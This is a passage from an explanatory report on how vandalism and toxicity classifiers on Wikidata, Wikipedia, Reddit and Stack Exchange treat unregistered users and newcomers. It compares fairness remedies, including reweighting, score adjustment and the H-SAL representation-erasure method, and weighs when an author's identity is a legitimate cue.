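| WDVD with reweighted training edits | 0.314 | 0.973 | 11.5 |
| ORES combined with FAIR-E | 0.238 | 0.967 | 11.8 |
| FAIR-E, which checks the fact itself | 0.177 | 0.865 | 5.6 |

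FAIR-E estimates whether the parts of a statement fit together. For example, it can learn that a subject with a citizenship is unlikely to be an instance of "animal". FAIR-S uses 14 features, such as how often people have edited the item and what kind of change the edit makes. Its remaining bias probably comes from features that happen to correlate with registration.

The reweighted version penalises mistakes on harmless edits by unregistered users, and on vandalism by registered users, more heavily during training. An even simpler method lowers each unregistered user's score by raising it to a power, here 3.22, which turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.5 into 0.11. This requires no retraining, and in this test it preserved slightly more accuracy than leaving out the user features. Bias against a group can therefore be reduced without removing identity. Heindorf and colleagues still have a good reason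 to prefer FAIR-S, because its decisions are easier to explain to someone whose edit has disappeared.

Even the best remedy lost more than a third of WDVD's PR-AUC. Some of that loss may not be real, because the test counts it as an error when a detector catches a registered vandal whom the reviewers overlooked. The blind check suggests there were many such vandals. Nobody has measured the remedies on a large set of blind labels, so the true loss is unknown.

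### Wikipedia's edit scores

Wikipedia used ORES for years to help volunteers find damaging edits. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, built a successor for 47 languages that predicts whether other editors will undo an edit. They trained it with and without features about the user. The last column of the table is the share of unregistered users' edits that a model flags, divided by the share for registered users.

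| Model | AUC, all users | AUC, unregistered users only | Ratio of flagged shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every unregistered user | 0.75 | 0.50 | – |
| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 | 20.02 |
| New model without user features | 0.84 | 0.78 | 3.08 |
| New model with user features | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.54 |

User features reduce the number of edits volunteers have to check. To catch 75 out of every 100 bad edits, they would have to check about 375 edits in the ranking without these features and 268 in the ranking with them. This is the best practical argument for using identity, because volunteers don't have time to check every edit.

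However, the features hardly help to distinguish good from bad edits among unregistered users, where the AUC rises only from 0.78 to 0.79. Most of the overall gain seems to come from ranking unregistered users as a group above registered ones. Volunteers get a better list because they spend more of their time checking unregistered users, so harmless contributors in that group face more scrutiny.

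Trokhymovych and colleagues consider a model fairer the closer its ratio is to 7.93, the ratio for edits that editors actually undid. By this standard, the model with user features is fairer than the one without. But if Wikipedia's editors are as suspicious of unregistered users as Wikidata's reviewers were, 7.93 partly reflects their prejudice, and a model can match it by copying that prejudice. The measure also counts good and bad edits together, so a bias ratio for harmless edits alone, like the one for Wikidata, would show more directly what well-meaning newcomers experience.

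Wikimedia has since moved its models to a newer service, Lift Wing. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Migrate Finnish Wikipedias VakauttajaBot to Lift Wing*, the old ORES models run there alongside newer "Revert Risk" models meant to replace them. Wikimedia Phabricator records that the scores were still in use in February 2026, when an outage disrupted the recent-changes filters. For Wikidata, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* describes a plan to replace the ORES models with one based on BERT. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues (2025) report that their new Wikidata model, which uses a language model to assess an edit's content, outperforms the system in production.

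A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would let automatic filters act on a Revert Risk score before the software saves an edit. A biased score could then block a harmless edit before anyone has seen it, rather than just making a volunteer review it unnecessarily.

### When an author cue is legitimate

Whether an author cue is a fault depends first on what the score is for. A moderator deciding which accounts deserve attention needs to know what those accounts have done. Kumar, Hancock and Durumeric (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, studied 929,000 accounts that had posted over 14 million toxic comments in 18 months, about 15 each on average. Reviewing such an account once may be more useful than judging its comments one by one, and a classifier used for this purpose should recognise repeat offenders.

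The case for using the author's identity is much weaker if the score is meant to judge a message. Heindorf and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge an edit by its content and not by who made it. The slogan about Piraeus is the hardest example for this view, because the words alone were not enough and the author's record pointed to the right answer. But a record only makes one reading more likely and doesn't show what the person meant this time. The other comments in the discussion might settle the meaning without holding old offences against anyone.

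A website could use authors' identities to rank posts for moderators, then hide the identities while moderators judge the posts. Heindorf and colleagues suggest hiding user information from Wikidata's reviewers, but warn that reviewing could take more work because reviewers could no longer skim registered users' edits. This would matter less if the ranking already accounted for the author. The ranking would still expose some people to more scrutiny than others, so the site would also need to check a random sample of posts to find what the ranking misses.

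A person's own record of rejected comments is also better evidence than membership of a group, because it reflects what that person did. Being unregistered or having a new account is not misconduct. An offensive username falls in between, because the person chose it and other people have to read it. A site can forbid the name, but a polite comment posted under it is not abusive.

Developers can examine and control a cue much more easily if they supply it explicitly. In the Gazzetta classifier, identity is a separate term, so a moderator could see the score with and without it. Nobody could do that with the classifiers for Waseem and Hovy's tweets, which could pick up the author's identity only from the wording. A separate term might also keep author cues out of the rest of the classifier, much as a placeholder can absorb the association between group terms and hate. Pavlopoulos and colleagues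 could have tested this by training with the user term and leaving it out when classifying new comments, but they did not.

People should also be able to change a cue that counts against them. Registering removes one disadvantage on Wikidata, but WDVD also considers how many edits a user has made. Harmless edits made within a week of a user's first edit received vandalism scores that were on average 119 times as high as those for other users' harmless edits, although the newcomer group probably includes unregistered users. Earlier studies that Heindorf and colleagues cite found that newcomers are much more likely to stop editing if software undoes their edits. Some will therefore leave before they have made enough edits to lower their scores.

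Reform is harder to allow for, because people can become more or less toxic over time, which makes an old record an unreliable guide to present behaviour. After Reddit closed many communities in June 2020, 15.6% of the affected users left and the others became 4.1% less toxic overall, but a small group became much more toxic, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) found that before 2013, users of Reddit and Wikipedia tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, and that the trend later reversed.

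*You Are What You Tweet* suggests giving old posts less weight or ignoring them after a time. It also notes that suspended users often return under a new name. A classifier that treats every new account leniently helps these users, but treating them all with suspicion punishes genuine newcomers. Investigating suspicious accounts individually avoids this choice, and Wikipedia's rules for temporary accounts allow it. Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* explains that users with access to the IP addresses may use them in investigations, but must not publicly connect an account to its address when explaining a block.

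### Erasing author traces from a text's representation

A newer approach tries to erase the remaining traces of the author from a language model's internal representation of a text. Most such methods need a label for each author, such as gender or country. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, the study of helpful posts on Stack Exchange, introduces H-SAL, which needs only the self-descriptions people write for their profiles.

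H-SAL has four steps:

1. A language model turns each question and answer into a vector x, and the author's self-description into a vector h.
2. The program averages the products of x and h over all n examples, which gives the matrix Ω = (1/n) Σ xhᵀ. An entry is far from zero if one number in the answers tends to vary together with one number in the profiles.
3. A singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions in the answer vectors that are most strongly connected with the profiles. The main experiments use the top 50, which form the columns of a matrix U.
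4. The program removes these directions from every answer: x̂ = (I − UUᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix. A simple classifier then learns to predict helpfulness from x̂.

For example, if the last step removes the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) from x = (2, 1), it first finds that x extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along u. Subtracting 2u leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. The classifier can still use everything at right angles to u.

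In one test, the researchers grouped similar display names into clusters and compared how often the classifier recognised helpful answers from each cluster. The gap in the table is twice the standard deviation of these rates, so zero means the rate was the same for every cluster. No author appeared in both the training and test data, and the figures are averages over three language models.

| Community | Gap, original | Gap, random directions removed | Gap, erasure with name labels | Gap, H-SAL | Accuracy, original → H-SAL |
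|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 69.2% → 67.5% |
| Mathematics | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 64.0% → 62.1% |
| Super User | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 71.1% → 70.1% |
| English | 9.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 63.5% → 61.5% |

H-SAL had the smallest gap in all four communities. The classifier had not seen these authors before, so H-SAL can't have achieved this merely by removing information about individuals in the training data. Removing 50 random directions had much less effect, so the choice of directions matters. The comparison with label-based erasure is less fair, because that method removed fewer directions. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks, because guessing would give 50%. On Stack Overflow, the classifier lost about 9% of its advantage over guessing.

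The results for other attributes were mixed. On Stack Overflow, the gap between users with high and low reputation fell from 8.6 to 0.3 points, but the gap between men and women rose from 0.3 to 1.5. It is debatable whether erasing reputation is fair, since a good reputation partly reflects earlier answers that readers found helpful.

H-SAL has not been tried on disruptive posts, where it would be more important to compare how often it wrongly flags different people's harmless posts. The researchers also left out users without a sufficient self-description, who probably include many newcomers. H-SAL can still process a newcomer's post because it needs profiles only to find the directions, but those directions come from users who had described themselves.
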